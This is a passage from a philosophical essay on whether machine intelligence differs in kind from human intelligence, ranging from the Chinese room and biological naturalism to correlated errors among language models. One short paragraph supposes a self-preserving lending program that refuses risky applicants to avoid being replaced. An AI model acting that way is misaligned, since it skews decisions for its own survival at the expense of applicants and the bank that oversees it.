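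Matching the units removes some of the contrast in checking and correction, but not the contrast in motivation, since only the officer has hunger, ambition and a job to lose. Cabitza and Colombo agree that a model has no lived world or purposes of its own and takes no responsibility for what it produces. They think the important questions are which operation people have handed to the machine and who checks the result. Those questions are useful for deciding whether to use a model, but they are different from the question in premise 2. To find out whether two decision processes differ, researchers have to compare the processes themselves, which they can do fairly if they give both sides the same resources.

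### Predicting people's choices

Researchers can also compare the two by building a model that behaves as much like people as possible. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on records of the choices people made in psychology experiments. *Nature* published the work in 2025. If the resulting model predicts what people choose, that might suggest it goes through similar steps.

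An experiment called the two-step task distinguishes two ways of making decisions. A player chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the blue planet otherwise, while ship B does the reverse. The player may find a coin on either planet. Suppose she takes ship A, lands on the blue planet and finds a coin. If she simply repeats the choice that was rewarded, she will take ship A again. If she plans, she will switch to ship B because it is more likely to take her back to the blue planet. With the blue planet worth 1 and the red planet 0, ship A is worth 0.3 and ship B is worth 0.7. Psychologists call the first strategy *model-free* and the second *model-based*, because the second uses a model of where the ships go.

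People differ in which of these strategies they use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, reports that when the model played the game by itself, its mix of model-free, mixed and model-based play was much like the human one. The critique also reports that when Centaur predicted people's choices in the task, the average of −ln *p* was 0.51, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Centaur therefore typically gave that choice a probability of about 60 per cent (e^−0.51), compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss between two options.

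One objection in the critique is that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out the value of the first choice from what it leads to. But Centaur might have learned to plan in training, just as Haiku acquired a mechanism for adding 36 and 59 without anyone designing it. Centaur's choices can't show whether it did, because a player could imitate planning with a short rule. She would repeat her first choice after a usual flight that earned a reward or an unusual flight that didn't, and switch otherwise. This rule can produce a planner's choices after any single flight without the player ever thinking about which planet she wants to reach.

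*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It adds that Centaur could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people had produced them. If so, a good fit to human choices shows that the choices are regular, but little about whether Centaur reaches them by the same steps as people. The drift-diffusion model is more informative about those steps because it proposes a running total and a boundary, so neuroscientists could look for the running total in a monkey's brain. To find out whether Centaur plans, researchers will have to look inside it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku, and check whether altering a feature for one planet changes the choice of ship.

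### The same dilemma in different words

If a model and people respond differently to the same change in a question, their processes must differ somewhere. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a clear case in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study that compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas.

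In dilemmas that set self-interest against other people's interests, the models gave more altruistic answers than the participants. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting. People have this bias too, so the difference was one of degree. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias again. They also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people did not share.

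Suppose someone discovers that a colleague is falsifying her expenses. "Should I report her?" and "Should I keep quiet?" offer the same two options, so a model that answers "no" to both recommends keeping quiet in the first case and reporting her in the second. We can also measure this bias in a model whose answers vary. If only the options mattered, the chances of a "yes" to each question would add up to 100 per cent. If each were 40 per cent, the 20-point shortfall would come from the model's bias towards answering "no".

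Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models shifted their judgments after an even smaller change, when the labels on two options went from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold, because the formatting of the options distorted them. This weakens reports that models resemble people as much as reports that they differ.

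People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when the act is impersonal, such as diverting a runaway trolley, than when they have to push someone onto the tracks. *A moral Turing test* describes the same pattern in two versions of GPT-3.5. This similarity is weak evidence that the models decide as people do, because philosophers and psychologists have written about trolley problems for decades, and a model trained on their work could reproduce the usual answers without anything like a reluctance to push.

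The tendency to answer "no" is better evidence, because it shows that most of those models processed wording differently from people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* suggests that the models may lack the consistent reasoning that moral philosophy requires. But GPT-4o did not share the tendency, even though it also runs on chips and has no body, which is evidence against a biological explanation. The cause must therefore lie in how developers built or trained the other models, and different training might remove the tendency. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may already behave differently. Anyone who defends premise 4 by arguing that biology itself matters needs to find a difference that no training could remove.

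## Whether intelligence needs a living body

Training can change almost any behavior of a language model, but it cannot make the hardware that runs the model alive. A living cell uses food to rebuild itself and dies when the rebuilding stops. If intelligence depends on being alive in this sense, people and machines differ in kind even when they give the same answers. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether minds could exist in anything except living tissue. Most were thinking of pain or consciousness, so their conclusions don't always apply to intelligence.

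### The same capacity in different bodies

The case against premise 4 starts with Hilary Putnam's 1967 criticism of the theory that every mental state is identical with one kind of brain state. People, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If the theory were right, they would all have to share some physical state that occurs whenever they are in pain and at no other time. Putnam thought this almost certainly false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents his argument, a mental state that can occur in several kinds of physical state cannot be identical with any one of them.

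Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, gave three reasons to expect this. First, brains can reorganise themselves, so a right-handed person who suffers an early brain injury may develop language in the right half of the brain. Second, unrelated species often evolve similar solutions to the same problem, such as eyes and wings (*convergent evolution*), and Block and Fodor saw no particular reason why pain in a distant species should have the same physiology as pain in people. Third, if psychological terms can apply to machines, somebody could probably build a machine with our psychology and a quite different physical make-up.

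The appeal to machines cannot count against premise 4, because it assumes that a machine could have a psychology. The biological examples are better evidence. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, and its last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. Its cleverness is a good reason to think that intelligence doesn't require a brain laid out like ours. But the octopus still thinks with neurons, so a defender of premise 4 can accept everything Putnam said about animals and still hold that intelligence requires living cells.

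*Cognition spaces* (2026) extends cognition to single cells, swarms and artificial networks by defining it broadly, as the capacity to sense, process and respond to information. A thermostat arguably has that capacity, so the definition can't settle whether a machine has the kind of intelligence in dispute.

Temperature is a well-understood example of one property with several physical bases. In a gas, it is the average energy of the moving molecules. In a solid, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, it depends on how strongly they vibrate. A vacuum has no molecules but can still have a temperature because of the radiation in it. Yet we don't usually say that a hot brick and a hot gas have different kinds of temperature. A defender of premise 4 can say that intelligence is one thing in people and another in machines, but has to explain why that difference matters more than the one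 between the brick and the gas.

### Which differences count

Some philosophers doubt that multiple realization is common even among animals. Lawrence Shapiro's best-known example is a pair of corkscrews with the same design, one steel and one aluminium. He counts them as one realization because the difference in metal does not affect how they pull corks. A waiter's corkscrew, which levers against the rim of the bottle, and a winged one, which uses gears, do work in different ways.

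Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned this into a test in 2012. To pass, two things must do the same job through different features. According to Shapiro and Polger, human eyes and the compound eyes of insects fail. Both do the same thing in the same way when described loosely, but a closer description shows that they do different things, because they respond to different wavelengths of light.

An experiment on ferrets raises the same difficulty. Researchers redirected nerve fibres in unborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, but not as well as ordinary ferrets. Shapiro objects that their vision differed along with the brain tissue, so the experiment does not show the same capacity in two materials.

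If Shapiro and Polger are right, few mechanisms can do any particular mental job, but that doesn't mean the mechanism has to be alive. If a chip could do exactly what a neuron does, in the same way, then by Shapiro's test the two would be like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. The difference in material would be irrelevant, so this would not be multiple realization. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, accepts that such a chip is logically possible but doubts it could happen with real minds.

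John Bickle instead argues from the molecules involved in memory. The same chain of chemical reactions turns short-term memories into lasting ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. By altering a single protein in the chain, experimenters have produced animals that learn normally but can't keep what they learn. Ken Aizawa replies that the proteins themselves vary between species. Even if they were identical, that would tell us little about whether a different mechanism could do the same job, if Bickle's own explanation is right. He says evolution rarely alters molecules on which cells depend, because most changes to them do harm. Animals would then share the mechanism because they inherited it.

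### Replacing neurons one at a time

In one thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a silicon chip that responds to any incoming signals exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring cells behave as before, and so do you. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until your whole brain consists of chips. You still talk, plan and recognise your friends.

In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined gradually replacing your brain cells with chips that function the same way, to ridicule the idea that meaning depends on living tissue. If it did, he suggested, you would keep talking as you do now but gradually stop meaning anything by it. David Chalmers later applied the thought experiment to consciousness. Either your experience would survive in the chips, or it would disappear while you went on describing it in the same words.

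Block replies that this begs the question, because if consciousness depends on living neurons, something would happen to it as they disappeared. Seth adds that the patient need not notice, since experience can change without the person experiencing the change. These replies are less effective for intelligence. The patient can still solve the same problems by the same steps, down to the exchanges between single cells, so even someone who accepts Block's psychologism has no reason to call her unintelligent.

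The argument's weak point is its assumption that a chip could replace a neuron. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution has left the brain's signalling inseparable from its metabolism, the chemistry that keeps its cells alive. Neurons signal with chemicals as well as electrical pulses. Nitric oxide, for example, passes through cell membranes and affects whatever cells it reaches, so replacement chips would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between them. Seth adds that some of a neuron's pulses seem to protect it from a build-up of harmful chemicals. A chip replacing that neuron would have to produce the same pulses even though it has no such chemicals to clear.

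The engineers could instead try to simulate all this chemistry. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computing. A simulated brain that ran millions of times too slowly would not have our mental abilities in any useful sense, because catching a ball or following a conversation requires responding in time.

Chalmers answers the demand for an exact copy by pointing out that neurons don't repeat their own behavior exactly either. If a neuron fires between 18 and 22 times each time it receives the same stimulus, a chip that fires 19 times is doing what the neuron might have done. An approximate copy would be easier to build, but engineers would still have to make it respond to nitric oxide.

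Cao makes it seem unlikely that anyone will build a silicon copy of a whole brain, but a machine can be intelligent without being a copy. Cao limits her doubts to an organism's mental life as a whole. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and she mentions artificial networks for vision as relatively successful examples. If the thought experiment works, it shows that a silicon brain wired like ours could think. But the parts of a language model don't correspond to neurons, so the experiment wouldn't be evidence either way about whether language models think.

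Cao's position also differs from a stricter one that Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, attributes to Block's recent work. Cao thinks biology matters because of what it does, and doubts that anything else could do it. On the stricter view, even a machine that carried out all the brain's computations would lack a mind, or at least consciousness, because it did not use living processes. Since Block has called intelligence a functional kind, his doubts about machines bear mainly on consciousness. Pelczar rejects both positions. He argues that any system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has the same thoughts, whatever process it uses, even if it looks up its outputs in a vast set of spreadsheets.

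### The Chinese room

John Searle gave defenders of biology a more direct argument in 1980. He imagined himself in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. The book tells him which characters to send back for the ones he receives, and its rules are so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

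The *systems reply* is that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, book and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system but, Searle argued, he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer is less decisive than it seems, because the man who has memorised the book can discuss a fire fluently in Chinese without knowing, in English, that anyone has mentioned one. We could describe him as having two unconnected sets of abilities, and if so, his sincere report in English that he understands nothing is evidence about only one of them. In *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Thomas Fuchs (2022) denies that the whole system understands, because it isn't conscious. But the story doesn't show that the system lacks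 consciousness or that understanding requires it.

The size of the task also makes the man a poor witness. A language model that uses all of its trillion weights does roughly two trillion multiplications and additions for each token. Someone who did one of these a second, without sleeping, would need about 63,000 years to produce a single token. It's no surprise that he would fail to notice the conversation, since a single neuron in a speaker's brain is not aware of it either.

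Other critics gave the program a body. In the *robot reply*, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so the word for "hamburger" is connected with seeing and picking up hamburgers. Searle responded by putting the man inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and some of his replies move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still just matches shapes. Searle's response again relies on what the man knows, but you can see even though the cells in your visual system receive only pulses and have no knowledge that the pulses come from your eyes.

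Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He also allowed that anything with the same causal powers as a brain could have a mind. He expected these powers to depend on biochemistry, as photosynthesis and milk production do. But he never identified the powers that produce understanding, so nobody can check whether a chip has them. At best, the Chinese room shows that a program alone is not enough for understanding. Understanding might also require living tissue, or it might instead require a connection to the world or some physical process that an engineer could build.

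### Storms and calculators

Searle also compared intelligence to rain. He thought a simulated brain was no more likely to think than a simulated storm was to make anyone wet. Fuchs makes the same point using hurricanes. Whether the comparison works depends on what is being simulated.

Suppose a phone program simulates the keys and circuits of an old pocket calculator. If you enter 7 + 5, it shows 12, and a shopkeeper can use that answer to charge a customer. The simulation adds just as well as the original calculator did. By contrast, a weather program that predicts 12 millimetres of rain doesn't produce any water.

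Seth argues that a simulation is certain to produce the thing it simulates only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation is sufficient for addition, which is itself a computation, but not for rain, which consists partly of water, or for digestion, which requires food. Seth doubts that consciousness is a computation, but he says that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence, because intelligence is broadly about doing things.

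The loan officer's decision contains something of each. If a program simulated her closely enough to reach her decisions by the same steps, its refusals would be as usable as hers, and the applicant would not get her 20,000 either way. The officer's unease is more like the storm, because the program could represent it and let it affect the decision without anything in the machine feeling uneasy.

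Fuchs avoids this result by denying that computers calculate at all. He argues that calculating means aiming at a result and judging whether it is correct, and that nothing is right or wrong for the program. He compares the computer to a clock, which doesn't know what time it is. His position is consistent, but it makes the disagreement partly about the word "calculate". If calculating requires an awareness of aims, the phone doesn't calculate, but it still gives the shopkeeper the right total, and we need another word for what it has done.

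Fuchs's claim has a better argument behind it. The marks on the phone's calculator display mean twelve because people use them that way, and the phone has no use for the number. A creature counting its remaining food would have a use for the number, because it could starve if it miscounted. Several of the strongest arguments that intelligence needs biology start from this difference.

### From prediction to life

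Seth offers the most developed recent version of biological naturalism, which he defines as the claim that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He begins with perception. On his account, the brain predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and uses the error to improve its guess about what is in the world, and what we consciously see is its current best guess.

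The brain also makes guesses about the body, but here it needs control more than accuracy. When you stand up, your blood pressure has to rise briefly or you may faint. In such cases a prediction can serve as a target, and the body reduces the error by changing its state to match. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, whereas a chair just looks a certain way. He thinks brains probably evolved to predict because organisms need to stay alive.

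Each neuron also regulates itself in this way to stay alive. Biologists use the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for the way a cell continually remakes its own parts and the membrane around them. A car factory isn't self-producing, because it makes cars rather than its own parts. Seth argues that we can't separate what a self-producing system does from what it is made of, whereas we can separate a program from the computer that runs it.

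To connect the cell with the brain, he uses the *free energy principle*, a mathematical theory of how things that persist must behave. In one common form, the free energy *F* is

*F* = *D* − ln *p*(*o*)

Here *o* is the organism's sensory input, and *p*(*o*) is the probability its model of the world gives that input. *D* measures how far the organism's present guess about the causes is from the best possible guess, and is never negative. An animal can lower *F* by improving its guess, which reduces *D*, or by acting to bring about more probable sensory input. Suppose its model gives a normal body temperature a probability of 0.99 and a dangerously low one a probability of 0.001. The second term is then 0.01 at the normal temperature and 6.9 at the low one. A cold animal that shivers or finds shelter lowers this term and stays alive. Perceiving well and surviving therefore both lower *F*.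 Seth suspects that *F* is also, in some physical sense, the same as the energy that drives metabolism, but he acknowledges that scientists still dispute this and the principle's broader claims.

Someone could accept all of this and still think that machines are intelligent, because Seth's conclusion is about consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, thinks it could plausibly exist without consciousness, and says that his positive arguments apply "to consciousness specifically". He does say that some forms of intelligence might depend on biological processes that no computer could simulate well enough, but he doesn't name an ability that is out of reach. A defender of premise 4 would have to show that intelligence requires consciousness before using Seth's view to argue that machine intelligence differs in kind.

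### Whether these properties belong only to living things

Johannes Kleiner agrees with Seth that researchers too readily assume consciousness is computation. But in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems. Seth stresses that a digital program moves from one step to the next, whereas living processes unfold in continuous time, a theme that also appears in Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Kleiner answers that some experimental chips also run in continuous time.

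One of Seth's own examples supports this objection. In the 1990s, the engineer Adrian Thompson configured chips by trial and selection, in imitation of evolution. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how far their components were from the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. The circuits' behavior was tied to their physical material, much as Seth says of brains, but nobody would call them alive.

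Kleiner thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they tie consciousness to a definite property, such as self-regulation or continuous timing, engineers may build it, and the theory will then attribute consciousness to a machine. If they keep moving to whatever property machines still lack, the theory only records the current state of engineering. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, goes further and argues that, because researchers already combine evolved and engineered materials, it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

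Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism by what it denies. A functionalist believes that everything able to feel pain shares some organisation that mathematics could describe. Biological naturalism would then be the view that there is no such shared description. Since engineers need a description to work from, they couldn't build a conscious machine by design. This definition avoids the dilemma, but researchers would have to show that no description of any sort will do, and a failure to find one so far would be weak evidence of that. The definition also doesn't explain why life should matter.

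Seth can accept much of the original objection, because he allows that a system not based on carbon might count as living. He says that a conscious AI would have to be alive, and for him the important distinction is whether a system keeps itself in existence.

### Thinking as part of staying alive

On the *enactive* view, the mind is something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings, and it goes back to the simplest living things. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson uses the example of a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar is food because the bacterium needs it to go on existing, not because of chemistry alone. The bacterium's needs therefore make some parts of its surroundings better for it than others. Thinking, on this view, is a much more elaborate way of making sense of a world in which things matter to the thinker.

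Experiments complicate this example. In the 1960s, researchers found that bacteria also swam towards chemicals that resemble sugars but that they could not use as food, which suggests that the steering mechanism can work separately from the need it serves. Later research cited by Seth indicates that metabolism does guide some bacteria's movements. Either way, a bacterium has as much at stake as any other living thing, but it can't read a loan file. Having something at stake is clearly not sufficient for the kind of intelligence in question, so enactivists need to show that it is necessary.

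Fuchs argues that intelligence requires self-awareness and self-awareness requires life, so the difference between people and computers is "fundamental" and not just gradual. Problems exist only for beings with goals, he says, so a computer never has a problem to solve. In his view a computer also never decides anything, because deciding means imagining alternatives and the future. The loan officer can picture the woman missing a payment next spring, while the program produces 14 per cent and compares it with 10. Of the arguments for biology, Fuchs's comes closest to premise 4.

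Fuchs's argument depends mostly on his definition of intelligence as the ability to see oneself and one's situation from a higher viewpoint, as a walker does when marking trees to find the way back. Seth, by contrast, suggests that a desert ant that learns its way home is arguably intelligent. The ant probably fails Fuchs's standard, as the computer does, although it is alive and has a great deal to lose. His definition therefore separates self-aware beings from everything else, and it excludes many living things as well as computers.

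He also mentions a program that had learned to identify cows from pictures taken in fields, and then mistook a cow on a beach for a ship. He infers that it had never really recognised a cow. The mistake shows that the program was relying on the background, but training it on more varied pictures can correct that. His case can't depend on this mistake, because he says elsewhere that a robot would not be intelligent even if it gave the perfect answer in every conceivable situation.

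In January 2025, *Nature* published *Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence*, a letter by Federico Benitez, Cecilia Heyes, Gualtiero Piccinini and Thompson. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Thompson's Nature Letter (2025)*, they based "never" on whether it makes sense to attribute such intelligence to a computational system, rather than on forecasts about engineering. This argument depends on what "human-level intelligence" means. If it means doing the cognitive tasks that people do, language models already do many of them with no stake in their own survival, and each new success counts against the claim. If it means thinking as a creature with needs of its own, no test result could count against the claim, but the claim could be true even if a machine outperformed people at everything they asked of it.

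### Machines that look after themselves

Even if enactivists are right about what thinking requires, machines might be able to meet those requirements. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, 2019) proposed robots modeled on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal state. Most AI systems pursue goals that somebody else has given them, but the overriding goal of these robots would be to preserve themselves. Man and Damasio suggested building them from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot would register pressure and damage across its body. It would then judge its actions partly by their effect on its own condition. They thought such machines might acquire something equivalent to feelings and would cope better with unfamiliar surroundings.

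If someone crushed a robot that heads for a charger, its program would survive because the engineers have a copy. A designer who wanted a robot to have more at stake could store what it had learned in the physical state of its own circuits. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called this *mortal computation*, because what such a machine has learned dies with the hardware. Hinton was interested in saving energy, not in imitating life.

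Seth accepts that robots could have real homeostasis of a non-biological kind, but says they would still lack autopoiesis because they would not produce their own parts. Self-production does substantially distinguish living things from any present machine, but it seems to allow for intermediate cases. A robot might replace a worn joint from a store of spares, make the joint itself, or make most of its components from raw material and depend on people for the rest. No single step in this series seems to be the point at which thinking becomes possible.

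If somebody built a machine at the far end of the series, Seth might call it alive. Premise 2 would then be false of that machine, even though it had no cells or biological ancestors. On this account, today's machines lack a way of organising matter that so far only living things have. Enactivists can still say that a loan program or a language model differs in kind from a person, but not that it differs because it is a machine.

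A bank would have little reason to buy a lending program that tries to preserve itself. Such a program might refuse a risky applicant because a default would lead the bank to replace the program. A human loan officer may already reason this way to protect their job.

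## Relying on and trusting a decision-maker that works differently

A bank choosing between a loan officer and a program can compare how well each has predicted which borrowers would repay, and it may not care that only one of them is alive. If the program has the better record, the bank seems to have a good reason to use it, however strange its decision process is.

### When a good record is enough

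Doctors often rely on treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder for more than half a century, although researchers are still unsure why it works. Doctors used both drugs because experience and clinical trials had shown that they helped patients.

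Doctors have sometimes relied on explanations that were wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after less drastic surgery. A patient who asked her surgeon for reasons would have received a clear but wrong explanation.

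Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend relying on medical programs whose workings nobody can follow. On their view, which they call *computational reliabilism*, a doctor is justified in believing a program's results if a reliable process produced them. Suppose a hospital has a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Its developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether the results depend on some quirk of the model. The hospital can find out how the program has performed elsewhere, and specialists can judge whether its doses make sense. If the program passes these checks, the doctor may believe that a dose is right without knowing how the program arrived at it.

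Durán and Jongsma doubt that an explanation could replace this evidence. Engineers often explain an opaque program by building another program that describes its workings in simpler terms, and the doctor then needs a reason to believe that description. Engineers can partly address this by checking the explanation by experiment, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they suppressed features in Haiku and its answer changed. But the doctor would then believe the explanation because of its record in such tests, so the argument for reliability applies to it as well.

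A program's record can justify a doctor's belief in its output, but people still have to decide what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first, but they would be accepting different risks.

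### From tested cases to new ones

Some writers think that insisting on programs people can understand leads to more deaths if those programs are less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend such programs against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". A case from the 1990s shows why accuracy on past records may not be enough to decide which program to use.

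In 2015, Rich Caruana and his colleagues recounted how researchers had trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program, whose rules the researchers could read, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers couldn't read it and feared it had learned similar rules, so they decided not to use it on patients.

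A reliabilist can answer that the programs had the wrong kind of track record. They had predicted deaths while doctors decided on treatment, and nobody had tested them in a hospital where they influenced who received it. Such a trial might have exposed the mistake, but some patients could have died first. The researchers did not need one to find the mistake because they had read the rule.

Even a good trial covers only some cases, and people extend its results to others by making assumptions about how the decisions are made. A British driving test lasts about forty minutes and usually includes no snow and no child running after a ball. The examiner can pass someone who parks and turns well because nearly everyone who can do that can also recognise a child and knows why to stop, abilities they acquired long before learning to drive. A program could park and turn perfectly without those abilities,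 so the examiner would learn much less about it from the same test. It might match a human driver in every situation tested and differ in the next, just as two functions can agree on every whole number from 1 to 5 and then give 6 and 126 for the next number.

People are not always safer than machines in new situations. Human drivers misjudge ice and fall asleep. But we know a good deal about when people fail, which helps us decide where to be careful. With an unfamiliar process, testers have to discover the weak points one by one. They can partly make up for this by running a program on millions of simulated journeys, far more than any person could drive, but they still have to think of the situations to include.

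A program's record can also fail to carry over to a new setting when the program stays the same. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. A bank that buys a program with an excellent record in another country has the same problem.

### Errors that fall on the same people

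A record usually describes one decision-maker at a time, so it leaves out what happens when many organisations use the same one. Suppose five judges each get 80 per cent of cases right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

So five mediocre judges together are more accurate than one system that is right 90 per cent of the time. Consulting five copies of that system leaves the accuracy at 90 per cent, because they all give the same answer.

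Banks don't normally vote on an applicant, but independence still helps her because she needs only one bank to accept her. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to five banks. In one version, each bank has its own officer, who wrongly refuses 20 per cent of them. In the other, all five banks use the same program, which wrongly refuses 10 per cent.

| | Five independent officers | One shared program |
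|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| People all five banks wrongly refuse | about 3 | 1,000 |

The program makes half as many mistakes, and every bank that adopts it improves its own record. But 1,000 good borrowers can't get a loan from any bank.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so using programs from different companies does not solve the problem as it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more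 accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low standard here. Exam writers try to make wrong answers tempting, so people who get a question wrong probably also agree more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figure, because two good models could both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. This might partly explain why accurate models agree so much.

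Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each of 20 firms ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked people at random, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, and if they had all used one model it would have been 75 per cent. However, every firm may have been right to reject some of these applicants, so the simulation shows how far the models agree but not how many good candidates they shut out.

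Shared errors also weaken the reassurance that a person gets from a second opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. If φ is the average correlation between their errors, then *k* judges are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main set of sentences φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9 per cent of cases.

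Other researchers have found the same pattern with larger panels. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth 3.5 independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the combined answers of 32 models matched the spread of human opinion about as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people. They could improve smaller panels by replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes. A bank that wanted a second opinion might therefore do better with a slightly less accurate program of a different design.

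People share errors too. The surgeons who removed too much tissue had learned the same theory, so a patient who sought a second opinion would probably have heard the same advice. Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three sets of sentences, more than the models' 2.2 to 2.5. But the comparison is biased towards people because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

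*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) offers a measure of how far failures fall on the same individuals, and says it applies equally to human decision-makers. A regulator would need to compare human and machine decisions in this way. If five loan officers trained at the same college distrust the same kind of applicant, replacing them with one program may leave such an applicant no worse off.

Philosophers disagree about how unfair the concentration of errors is. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that shutting out the same people on a large scale is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning a shared algorithm merely by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that applicants may benefit on average,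 because firms still hire about as many people and those who receive offers have more choice. In the loan example, though, the benefit goes to people who already had several offers, not to the 1,000 who have none.

Sharing a program can also harm the organisations that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one member. Suppose two employers hire from one ranking that places a weak candidate second. The first employer to choose hires the best candidate, and the second hires the weak one. With its own ranking, the second employer might have found someone better.

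### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will perform as it should, as we do with brakes, clocks and weather forecasts. *Trust* is reliance in which we also attribute good will or commitment to the trusted party, so that failure can be a betrayal. The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) illustrates the distinction with Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

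Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to have feelings towards us, and others require that we can hold it responsible. Ryan thinks AI systems meet neither requirement. They do satisfy accounts that treat trust as only a reasonable prediction of good performance, but he regards that as reliance rather than trust.

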